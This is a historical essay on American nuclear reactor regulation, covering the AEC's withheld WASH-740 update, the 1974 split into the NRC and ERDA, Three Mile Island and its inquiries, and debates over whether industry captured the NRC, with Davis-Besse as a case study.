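The Act also tightened the licensing process. After the Fermi dispute, Anderson attached amendments that made the ACRS permanent by law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. Changes in 2026 narrowed the committee's review.

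In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update WASH-740, because Congress would soon consider renewing the Price-Anderson Act and companies were planning much larger reactors. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new worst-case figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The AEC did not publish these figures. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in general terms that damage could be substantially greater than the 1957 estimate. Congress renewed the Act that year without the figures, and the AEC released the working papers only in 1973, under pressure from critics.

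The AEC defended itself by arguing that the figures were for an accident it considered extremely improbable, and that it had no satisfactory way to calculate the probability. Without a probability, readers could not tell how much weight to give the estimate of 45,000 deaths. But the AEC had published the 1957 study, which had the same weakness. It also kept acknowledging that a disaster was possible. Clifford Beck, its deputy director of regulation, told the Joint Committee in 1967 that nobody could say "with full certainty" that a large release of radiation would not occur.

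There is little evidence that withholding the update made any particular reactor less safe. At the time, the AEC informally barred reactors from city centres, though it was more willing to accept suburban sites. But the secrecy deprived Congress of figures directly relevant to the liability limit. When the papers came out, they also gave critics good reason to doubt what the AEC told them about other risks.

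### Calvert Cliffs

Orders for reactors rose sharply in the second half of the 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, but their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent. Utilities complained bitterly about delays.

Environmentalists complained about the warm water that power plants discharged into rivers and lakes, which could harm fish. The AEC replied that the 1954 Act let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed bills that would let it regulate warm water too, it opposed them unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared that nuclear power would otherwise be at a disadvantage against coal, a concern that belonged to its job of promoting nuclear power.

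The National Environmental Policy Act took effect on 1 January 1970 and required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its actions. The AEC proposed its detailed rules for complying that December. Under these rules, it would rely on other agencies' assessments of effects other than radiation. Its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if someone raised them at a hearing, and not before March 1971. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the rules in court.

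In July 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law. He held that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for opponents to raise environmental problems, but had to look for them itself at every important stage. It also could not rely on other agencies to certify that a plant met their own standards, because the law required someone to weigh each plant's benefits against its total environmental harm. Wright found the AEC's rule in "fundamental conflict" with that purpose. He also criticised the agency for drafting its rules slowly.

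The AEC believed that routine operation of nuclear plants did little environmental harm, and less than burning coal. Its staff were already overloaded, and it feared a "quantum leap" in the time needed to license a plant when the country needed electricity. These reasons show that it wanted to avoid licensing delays, but they don't prove that its promotional role caused the narrow rules. A purely regulatory agency with the same backlog might have resisted the extra work too. The rules also concerned environmental effects other than radiation, so the case is poor evidence that the AEC compromised reactor safety.

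James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, persuaded his fellow commissioners not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience that the AEC had been right to promote and protect nuclear power when it was getting started, but that companies should no longer expect the agency to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles". He said the AEC would act mainly as a referee serving the public interest. By then, the agency's handling of a more serious safety problem had become public.

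### The emergency cooling hearings

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water can escape, and emergency systems must pump in more before the fuel melts. The AEC had long treated the containment building as the last barrier if those systems failed. In October 1967 an AEC task force under the reactor safety expert William Ergen reported that a melted core could breach the containment. Public safety therefore depended much more on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

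The AEC had been planning a reactor in Idaho for such tests since the early 1960s, but poor management, design changes and lack of money kept delaying it. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC moved money from this project and other safety research on existing reactor types to development of the fast breeder. The ACRS and the regulatory staff objected, but Seaborg called the breeder "a priority national goal". Promotion changed a decision about safety research, and the 1961 separation had not given the regulators enough power to prevent it.

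In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests on an electrically heated model of a core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept about 90 per cent of the emergency water from reaching the core, and it flowed out through the same break. The model was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, and its water channels were very different. But the researchers had not expected the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to predict how real reactors would behave.

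The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder. In June 1971, before an internal task force had finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim criteria that emergency cooling systems had to meet. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a new group of critics, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories expressed some of the same reservations in milder language.

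The AEC held a single set of hearings to try to settle the question for all plants at once. They began in early 1972 and took 135 days over about a year and a half, and the transcripts filled more than 22,000 pages. The main dispute was whether anyone knew enough about emergency cooling to rely on the interim criteria. The AEC's experts disagreed with one another in public. The hearings revealed that two members of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had argued internally in 1971 that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing.

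The AEC's regulators answered that they had taken the failed tests seriously. They did not think the tests revealed a basic flaw in existing designs, and they had made cautious assumptions to allow for what they didn't know. The interim criteria effectively limited the heat a reactor could produce, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power. An agency concerned only with promotion would hardly have imposed that limit.

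The final rule, issued in December 1973, made small but important changes, including lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The public challenge thus led to a somewhat stricter standard. The record shows that the AEC hurried and withheld information partly to protect reactor orders and the breeder programme, but not that it knowingly chose an unsafe limit in 1971. Walker and Wellock conclude that the agency's haste and withholding of information lent support to the charge that it was too intent on promotion to attend to safety.

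## What did the 1974 split change, and what did Three Mile Island reveal about it?

In June 1973, six months before the AEC issued its final rule on emergency cooling, President Nixon proposed breaking up the agency. He mainly wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research under one administrator. That October, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States. In a television address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to consider the AEC proposal separately from the rest of his reorganisation plan so that it could pass quickly. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report that accompanied the bill, puts energy research first among the bill's purposes and stronger regulation second. It mentions addressing the conflict between promotion and regulation as an additional purpose.

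Supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted the split. According to the NRC's *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963-1975*, Nixon hoped that an agency devoted to licensing would license plants faster. Critics wanted a regulator with no stake in the technology, and one compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. *Smoking gun*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, adds a third group, the backers of coal, oil and solar power, who wanted a research agency that would also develop their favoured sources.

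These groups agreed on creating a new regulator, but some expected quicker approvals and others tougher conditions, so the NRC was likely to disappoint some of them from the start.

Nixon's bill would have changed little for the regulators. It would have renamed what was left of the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission, kept the sitting commissioners without a new Senate vote and left the regulatory staff organised as before. The Senate committee thought that staff "weak and undernourished". Only 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees worked in regulation, and in the 1974 budget year regulation received about 14 per cent of the AEC's spending on regulating and developing civilian reactors. Yet the AEC expected the number of reactors in the country to grow from 43 to 1,000 by the end of the century. The committee rewrote the bill to give the regulators their own research office and a new internal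 structure, and approved it by ten votes to none.

### What each agency received

President Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* on 11 October. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over nuclear weapons, naval reactors, reactor development and the national laboratories from the AEC, and research on coal, solar and geothermal energy from other agencies. The Senate committee expected about 84 per cent of ERDA's permanent staff to come from the AEC and worried that they would favour nuclear power. The Act therefore gave fossil fuels, solar power and conservation their own assistant administrators. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), an official history of the split, records that ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977.

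The NRC took over licensing and regulating civilian reactors and materials. It could also license ERDA's future demonstration reactors if they supplied a utility's customers or were meant to prove a design's commercial value. ERDA, which was developing the fast breeder, would therefore need the NRC's approval to run a demonstration plant. But ERDA remained responsible for safety at its own weapons plants, which had no independent safety overseer until Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988.

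Congress gave the NRC's commissioners much the same legal position as the AEC's, with a new limit on party membership:

| Subject | Rule in the 1974 Act | Pressure it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five, each with one vote | President |
| Terms | Five years, with one ending each year | President |
| Party | No more than three members from one party | President and the president's party |
| Removal | Only for cause, in the same words as the 1946 Act | President |
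| Other work | No other business or employment while serving | Industry |
| Quorum | Three members present | A small minority acting for the whole commission |

The rule on other work does not cover jobs that commissioners take after leaving office. The protection against the president was also incomplete. He chooses the chairman from among the five commissioners and can take away the chairmanship at any time, although he can remove that person from the commission only for cause. This mattered little while the chairman mainly spoke for the commission and presided at meetings, as under the original Act, but it would matter more as the chairman gained power.

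The Senate committee paid close attention to how information reached the commissioners. Under the AEC, a single director of regulation had supervised all the regulatory work because the commissioners were busy with weapons and reactor development. The committee thought that NRC commissioners, whose only job was regulation, could supervise the main offices themselves. The final Act created three main offices, for reactors, nuclear materials and research. It also created an executive director, but did not allow that official to prevent the heads of the three offices from going directly to the commissioners.

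This rule was meant to stop managers from suppressing safety concerns. It also revived Harold Smith's old worry about the AEC, that division heads would pick whichever commissioner suited them.

### What stayed the same

When the two agencies opened on 19 January 1975, the AEC's reactor rules, permits and licences remained in force. The Act also required the NRC to continue pending cases as if Congress had not passed it. The regulatory staff moved to the NRC with their files and work, and most had a year's protection against dismissal or pay cuts. President Ford made William Anders, one of the AEC's commissioners, the first chairman of the NRC.

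Starting over would have caused serious problems, because utilities had dozens of plants under construction and few people outside the AEC knew how to review them. But continuity meant the NRC began with the AEC's assumptions about which accidents mattered and how much to trust a plant's owner.

The new agency had more money. The Senate committee expected the operating budget for regulation to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in a year, with $53 million of the new total for safety research. The NRC could now choose research for its own purposes instead of relying on officials who were also trying to develop the breeder reactor. It still needed ERDA's laboratories for much of the work, and the Act required ERDA to provide these services for payment.

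Congress dropped the Senate committee's proposal that the NRC supply studies requested in good faith by parties to a licensing case, including citizens' groups that could not pay for their own. Without this provision, opponents kept their right to challenge a plant but had far less technical help than the company applying for the licence.

Ford said in a White House statement in January 1975 that creating the NRC "should end the concern" about one agency both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The split removed the formal conflict, because no NRC commissioner had to meet a target for building reactors, but it was harder to tell whether it had changed the staff's judgement.

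In 1977 Congress also abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had pushed strongly to promote nuclear power, and divided its work among several committees in each house. The NRC then answered to committees with different views of nuclear power, so it was more exposed to critics and no longer had one group of legislators who knew its work well.

### The accident

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel still needed cooling. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then failed to close, and reactor water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close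 it.

The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators cut back its flow because a gauge seemed to show too much water in the system. About half the core melted. The containment kept in most of the radioactive material, and investigators concluded that the releases would have a negligible effect on physical health.

The AEC approved the plant's construction in 1969, and the NRC issued its operating licence in February 1978. The main argument in the AEC's emergency cooling hearings had been about large pipe breaks, but the leak at Three Mile Island was small, and the emergency cooling equipment worked until operators turned it down.

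Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant built by the same manufacturer, and operators there had also reduced the emergency flow. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in time. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, studied the incident and became convinced that plants of this design were unsafe. Peter Bradford, then a commissioner, told a U.S. Senate hearing thirty years later that Creswell had visited him and his colleague John Ahearne on 22 March 1979. Creswell thought all nine plants should shut down until the problem was fixed.

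Creswell asked the two commissioners to keep his name secret, so they had to invent another reason for making enquiries. The accident happened six days later. The 1974 Act had guaranteed the heads of the main offices a way to reach the commissioners, but Creswell, an inspector with an unwelcome warning, evidently did not feel safe using the ordinary channels. Bradford's account shows that somebody at the NRC had recognised the danger and that the agency had not acted on it, though it does not prove that an earlier hearing would have prevented the accident.

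The NRC also handled the emergency badly. On 30 March, officials at its headquarters recommended an evacuation after misunderstanding a radiation reading. Governor Richard Thornburgh spoke to the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, and later advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave.

### What the inquiries found

President Carter appointed a twelve-person commission to investigate, under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, delivered on 30 October 1979, treated the accident mainly as a failure of people and organisations. The operators had made serious mistakes, but their training and the control room design had made them more likely. According to Time's *Energy*, a news report on the findings, the operators' training met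 the NRC's standards, which the commission considered "shallow".

The Kemeny Commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected overall safety. For example, once the staff had labelled a problem affecting many reactors "generic", they could license an individual plant without solving it. This allowed them to avoid repeating the same argument in every case, which was sensible if someone then solved the problem for all the plants. If no one did, the NRC could keep licensing plants with the problem unsolved.

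The inquiry linked these habits to the AEC. It saw evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC's practices, and the Kemeny Commission thought the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. A serving NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

That testimony is good evidence that the split had not fully changed the agency's attitudes, but weaker evidence that those attitudes caused the accident. Licence applicants had schedules and were impatient, so even an agency with no interest in promoting nuclear power might have put their applications ahead of reports from plants already running. The NRC also inherited a belief that good equipment could make up for human mistakes. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing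 Regulation*, recall an old maxim that the agency regulated "power plants not people". Critics of the AEC had also concentrated on equipment, especially emergency cooling, so favouritism towards the industry does not fully explain the neglect of operators.

The Kemeny Commission was especially critical of the NRC's management. It found that the commissioners' role was unclear, even to the commissioners, and that the main offices communicated poorly with one another. The commissioners had also stayed away from licensing cases because they might later have to judge them on appeal, although they had delegated most of those appeals to a board. The rules meant to keep them impartial were therefore part of the reason they knew little about the agency's main work. In 1974, the Senate committee had hoped that five full-time commissioners would supervise the offices directly, but this had not happened.

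The NRC commissioned a second inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, whose group reported in January 1980. It reached much the same conclusion as the first, that the agency was hardly being managed at all. The group thought the most serious weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, at both the utilities and the NRC. Like the first inquiry, it wanted a single administrator to replace the commission. This agreement carries some weight because the NRC had chosen and paid for the second inquiry itself.

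### One administrator or five commissioners

The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five-member commission with a new independent agency in the executive branch, headed by a single administrator. The president would appoint the administrator from outside the NRC, with the Senate's consent, for a long term that did not coincide with the president's, but could remove the administrator at any time. A separate committee of outsiders would monitor both the agency and the industry and report at least once a year. The ACRS would remain, with a stronger role.

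The proposal would have given up for-cause removal and most of the protection that comes from having several members. A president could have dismissed the administrator for approving too few reactors or for ignoring safety, and after Three Mile Island the public would have known to blame the president if he kept an administrator who ignored safety. Kemeny and his colleagues chose clear responsibility over insulation from the president because they had found an agency that nobody was running and had much less reason to worry about presidents interfering with it.

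The case for a single administrator was good in an emergency, when five commissioners with equal votes may take too long to agree. It was weaker for writing safety standards or deciding disputed licences, because those decisions allow time for argument, and a dissenting commissioner can expose a weakness that a single administrator would overlook or suppress.

In December 1979 Carter announced that he would keep the commission but strengthen its chairman. He replaced Hendrie as chairman with Ahearne, and Hendrie stayed on as a commissioner. Carter could remove him as chairman without giving a legal cause because the 1974 Act protected Hendrie's seat but not the chairmanship.

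President Carter's Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980, reproduced in CustomsMobile's copy of the federal code, transferred responsibility for emergencies at licensed plants and the agency's daily administration from the commission to its chairman. The five commissioners kept control of policy, rules and formal decisions in disputed cases. Under the Energy Reorganization Act, as amended, the chairman is now the "principal executive officer" but must still follow the commission's general policies and get its approval to appoint the heads of major offices.

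This division of the work was sensible because it gave one person command where speed mattered and left the slower decisions to the group. It also increased the president's influence, since the president could now remove the official who directed the staff from that position at any time, even though every commissioner's protection from removal looked the same as before.

Jack Devanney, an advocate of cheaper nuclear power, doubts that either choice mattered much. His *TMI Lessons* argues that reorganising a regulator does not change its incentives, because it gives the regulator no reason to weigh society's need for electricity against a tolerable level of risk. He is right that reorganisation cannot guarantee new priorities, as the 1974 split had shown. But the NRC's conduct did change after 1979 under the same five-member structure, which suggests that a bad accident and the criticism that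 follows can change an agency's incentives.

A later opinion article in City Journal cites the Kemeny Commission in arguing for faster approval of new reactors, and proposes a single administrator. The commission's administrator would have led an independent agency, but the article's would report to the secretary of energy, whose department promotes nuclear power. That would undo the separation Congress made in 1974.

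### Inspectors at the plant

After the accident, the NRC shifted its attention from issuing licences to monitoring how companies ran their plants. It suspended new operating licences until February 1980 and tightened the rules on training and emergency planning. It also set up an office to study operating data from all plants and look for warnings like the one from Davis-Besse. Longstreth and colleagues counted eight times as many NRC fines in 1987 as in 1978.

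The NRC also expanded a recent programme of resident inspectors, agency employees who work full time at a particular plant, and began to station two at each plant. A resident inspector can walk into the control room, watch a repair and talk to operators on a night shift, whereas a visiting inspector sees a plant whose staff have usually had time to prepare. An inspector who spends years among the same people may come to see problems as they do, so the NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

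Plant operators complained in a 1981 survey that the stream of new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their plants safely. They had an interest in saying so, but an operator's attention is limited, and a rule about a minor component can take some of it away from a major one. The number of fines shows that the NRC had become stricter, but not that it had made plants safer.

### Why the utilities policed one another

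In December 1979 the utilities that owned nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory organisation, meaning one through which an industry sets and enforces its own standards. The Kemeny Commission had called for a body like this. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to examine how each plant is run. It also collects reports of mishaps, circulates the lessons and accredits operator training.

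Unlike most companies, the nuclear utilities had reason to pay for inspections of their rivals, because an accident at one plant could cost them all a great deal. The accident at Three Mile Island happened at one company's plant, but the NRC stopped issuing operating licences to any company. The new rules and the public's distrust extended to the whole industry. Since 1975, federal law had also made every reactor owner liable for a share of the damages from a serious accident at anyone's plant, once private insurance ran out.

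The utilities could also be frank with one another. Most sold electricity in their own territories at state-regulated prices, so a company that told others how to avoid a shutdown did not lose customers to them. Their reactors were similar, so a lesson from one plant often applied directly to another.

INPO rates each plant and shows the chief executives how their companies compare, which embarrasses those at the bottom in front of the peers whose opinion they value most. It cannot revoke a licence, but the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when setting premiums. If a company still refuses to improve, the NRC can fine it or shut the plant, and INPO's pressure works partly because of that threat.

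INPO keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential. Managers may admit more to a visiting team if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, but people living near the plant cannot check whether the team was strict. Regulators as well as the industry have praised the system. Occupational Health & Safety's *Commissioner Dale E. Klein of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009) introduces a speech in which Klein explained to aviation officials why it had worked so well. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but the NRC tightened its own oversight in the same years, so it is unclear from the safety record how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

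## Has the nuclear industry captured the NRC?

The NRC became stricter after Three Mile Island, but within a few years critics were again accusing it of serving the companies it regulated. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had given in to pressure and left the industry "to regulate itself". It also reports that inspectors told the NRC's Inspector General they had been discouraged from finding violations.

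Carpenter and Moss define a regulator that is friendly to an industry as captured only if the industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned the regulator's policy away from the public interest. The NRC's own numerical limits on risk help show whether that happened.

### The 1987 House report

In December 1987, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs completed the study *NRC coziness with industry* (1988). The subcommittee's three Democrats voted for it and its two Republicans voted against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Calls for Firing of Nuclear Commissioner*. The Democrats concluded that the NRC had behaved like "the advocate for, and not the regulator of, the nuclear industry".

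One of the Democrats' examples was drug and alcohol use by workers on duty. Reports of it were rising, and the Democrats said the NRC had yielded to industry pressure by letting companies set their own policies. This comes close to the definition of capture, since it includes both a pressure and a policy. But a regulator can choose a voluntary approach in good faith, and the NRC made drug testing compulsory in 1989.

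In another example, the NRC's head of investigations, Ben Hayes, told a Senate committee that an internal document from 1983 had leaked to a Louisiana utility, apparently from a commissioner's office. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported his view that the leak gave the company a "tremendous advantage" in a safety investigation at its Waterford plant. House Democrats accused Commissioner Thomas Roberts of wrongly destroying evidence of the leak and asked President Reagan to dismiss him for malfeasance, one of the few grounds the law allowed. Roberts denied wrongdoing and kept his seat.

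Public Citizen's *Inspector General Finds Nuclear Agency Misled Congressman* (2000) describes a finding about a similar, later incident, in which the NRC shared an internal policy paper with the industry's trade association and then misled a congressman about it. Both incidents show that the industry had privileged access, which is a means of influence, but not that this access weakened a safety requirement.

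The NRC's chairman in 1987, Lando Zech, answered the House report by saying that nine of the country's 108 licensed plants were shut down for safety deficiencies. This suggests that the agency did not do whatever the industry wanted. But in its first 28 years the NRC used its strongest power, an enforcement order closing an operating plant, only once. That order closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where control room staff had been sleeping on duty. Nearly all the other closures must have happened without such an order.

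### Who pays for the regulator

The NRC gets most of its money from fees paid by the companies it regulates, which seems to give them leverage over it. Fees covered about $546 million of its $626 million budget in fiscal year 2004, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Companies pay an annual fee for each licensed reactor, plus an hourly charge for work on their own cases, such as reviewing an application. The hourly rate has been around $300 in recent years, though in 2024 Congress told the NRC to charge developers of advanced reactors less.

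A dissatisfied company can't threaten to withhold these payments or take them elsewhere, because it owes them by law and has no other regulator to go to. A longer review doesn't increase the NRC's budget either, because Congress sets the total, and income from hourly charges reduces what the NRC collects in annual fees. But the applicant pays for every extra hour, so it has good reason to complain about a slow review.

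The fees matter more in Congress. Licence holders pay for nearly all of the NRC's budget, so a cut saves them money and saves taxpayers very little. This gives licence holders a direct interest in a smaller regulator, whether or not its work is useful.

### The budget threat of 1998

In June 1998 a Senate subcommittee proposed cutting the NRC's budget by $90 million. *Appropriations for FY1999* (Humphries and Behrens 1998) estimated that this would have eliminated 700 of about 3,000 jobs over two years. Under the budget Congress passed, fees from licence holders were to cover all but about $20 million of the agency's $465 million, so most of the saving from the larger cut would have gone to them.

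The subcommittee also decided how much the Energy Department could spend on developing nuclear power. A month earlier its chairman, Senator Pete Domenici, had led the hearing recorded in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (1998). Congress had assigned promotion and regulation to separate agencies in 1974, but the same senators still controlled funding for both.

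Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, protested in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998) that the agency would lose nearly 40 per cent of the people who oversaw reactor safety. She also said many of the subcommittee's criticisms were old complaints from the industry. The full committee restored the money but kept the criticism, accusing the NRC of interfering in plant management and failing to adjust as the industry became safer.

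The industry pressed its case at a Senate hearing that July. Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus* reports that Joe Colvin, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the main trade association, called the NRC's procedures "overly prescriptive" and urged Congress to authorise the agency's budget only one year at a time. In the U.S. Senate record of the hearing, a senator complains that the NRC took four and a half years to approve transferring a plant's licence between two subsidiaries of the same company, although the plant's staff stayed the same.

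In the NRC's 1998 testimony, *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Programs and Nuclear Safety Regulatory Issues*, Jackson pointed out that the GAO and the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted stricter oversight. She said the NRC could not be "propelled back and forth by every current in the river". But she accepted much of the industry's case, including the complaint that the NRC rated plants by subjective standards.

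In the NRC's *High-Level Waste Testimony* (1999), Jackson told the senators that their hearing had helped to speed up reforms already under way. The NRC planned to cut 175 staff posts between 1998 and 2000. It had also abolished its office for analysing operating data, which it had set up after Three Mile Island to catch early warnings, and divided the work among other offices. A year later, according to Public Citizen's *NRC's Reduction in Nuclear Reactor Inspection Staff Poses Dangers* (2000), the NRC decided to cut about a fifth of the inspectors stationed at plants.

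In April 2000 the NRC introduced a new inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process. It combines inspectors' findings with figures that companies report, such as the number of unplanned changes in power, and gives each result a colour from green (acceptable) to red. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) traces the system to industry complaints that Congress took up. But Lochbaum, a regular critic of the NRC, liked the design too. In *Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists*, he commended the staff and said they had dealt with many of his group's concerns. A reform isn't evidence of capture merely because the industry asked for it, and this one addressed a real fault. The loss of inspectors is more troubling, because it reduced what the agency could observe directly.

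Whether this episode counts as capture is also debatable. Congress is entitled to decide how large a regulator should be, and some senators may have sincerely believed that the NRC wasted money. The industry lobbied and got part of what it wanted, but through elected politicians who could have refused. Because the pressure came through Congress, neither conflict-of-interest rules nor commissioners' protection from removal would have helped stop the threat. Funding that did not depend on an annual vote would have helped, but it would also have weakened democratic control.

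### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is the Ohio plant where a stuck valve in 1977 foreshadowed the accident at Three Mile Island. A six-inch-thick steel cap, called the vessel head, is bolted to the top of its reactor. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the head and contain the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction but can corrode steel if it leaks.

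In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed large cracks running around several nozzles. A nozzle cracked in this way might break off and shoot out of the head, leaving a hole through which cooling water would escape. The NRC identified twelve reactors that already had cracked nozzles or were very likely to develop them. In August it asked their owners to inspect by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The owners of ten agreed, and the owner of another proposed mid-January. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002.

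The NRC had no guidance on when to close a plant, so its staff borrowed five safety principles from its guidance on amending licences. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five. They drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. About a week later, the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The company offered to shut down by 16 February and, until then, to lower the reactor's temperature slightly and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official thought these measures were "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

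The staff's estimate of the risk did not support the delay. They put the chance of a nozzle failing and causing a leak at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance of such a leak damaging the core at about 1 in 370, which together add a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year. NRC guidance generally ruled out licence changes that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials said the extra risk would last only seven weeks, but it was still ten times the level suggested in the guidance on temporary exceptions. They also denied having used the estimate, although it appears in the assessment they sent to FirstEnergy a year later.

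In March 2002, with the reactor shut down, FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head and found three cracked nozzles. Beside them was a hole the size of a pineapple. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel down to a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick, which had bulged and started to crack. If the lining had broken, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and only the emergency systems could have prevented a meltdown. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the head could have lasted another two to thirteen months. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

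The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the main reason for the delay was to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also found that the NRC had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. The GAO later observed that the NRC could get that proof only by closing the plant and inspecting it.

Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman at the time, replied for all five commissioners that most of the findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the relevant experts had agreed unanimously that the extra weeks posed no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be the size they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. But he accepted that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner. The GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the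 financial motive, partly because nobody had documented the key meetings.

The delay meets part of the test for capture. A company asked for leniency to suit its schedule, and the NRC granted it, contrary to the agency's own numerical limits. But this was one decision, and the owners of the other high-risk reactors got little or no extra time. The experts' agreement is another possible explanation for the delay.

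The hole had other causes. It had been growing for at least four years. Between late 1998 and May 2001, FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid from the air coolers in the containment building 28 times, and the NRC's inspectors knew that acid was building up. A company official said he had shown one of them photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the vessel head in 2000. The inspectors did not understand what these signs meant and trusted the company to deal with them. The NRC kept rating the plant green. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004), the NRC's staff accepted that the agency needed to improve at spotting such problems.

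FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted in 2006 that employees had given the NRC false information about the company's own inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. This is some evidence against capture, because a company that controlled its regulator would have had less need to deceive it.

The changes that followed the 1998 hearing may have weakened the NRC's oversight of corrosion. The GAO thought that abolishing the operating-data office could have added to the NRC's ignorance about corrosion. The new inspection system kept minor leaks out of inspectors' reports, and in 2000 the NRC dropped its rarely used procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programmes. The Inspector General noted that considering FirstEnergy's costs was consistent with the agency's goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden", which Jackson had told the Senate was an aim of the reforms. Congress may therefore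 have influenced the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse as much as FirstEnergy did. Congress's influence can't be the whole explanation, since the NRC had known about boric acid corrosion since at least 1979.

### The commission's votes after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Two months later, the NRC's commissioners voted to give nearly half of America's plants more time and leeway to meet fire safety rules. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Chairman Gregory Jaczko cast the only vote against. The dispute over fire safety began before Fukushima, but it put the chairman at odds with his colleagues just as the commission was deciding what to learn from the accident.

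That October the other four commissioners, who came from both parties, wrote a letter complaining about how Jaczko ran the commission. The Nation's *Meltdown at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* still presented the quarrel as a sign that the industry had many friends at the agency.

The commissioners accepted some of their staff's main proposals. In March 2012 they ordered plants to keep portable equipment that could cool the fuel if normal power failed. They were less willing to require expensive changes to the plants themselves. Late in 2012 the staff recommended filters on the emergency vents of 31 reactors with containments similar to those at Fukushima. The filters would trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure. The commission ordered stronger vents without requiring filters, and it dropped the filter proposal in 2015.

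In January 2019 the commission voted three to two to remove another staff proposal from its final post-Fukushima rule. Companies had recalculated the floods and earthquakes their sites might face, and the staff wanted every plant to protect its emergency equipment against the new estimates. The majority preferred to deal with the hazards plant by plant. Stephen Burns, one of the two dissenters, was among the former chairs who later defended the NRC's independence.

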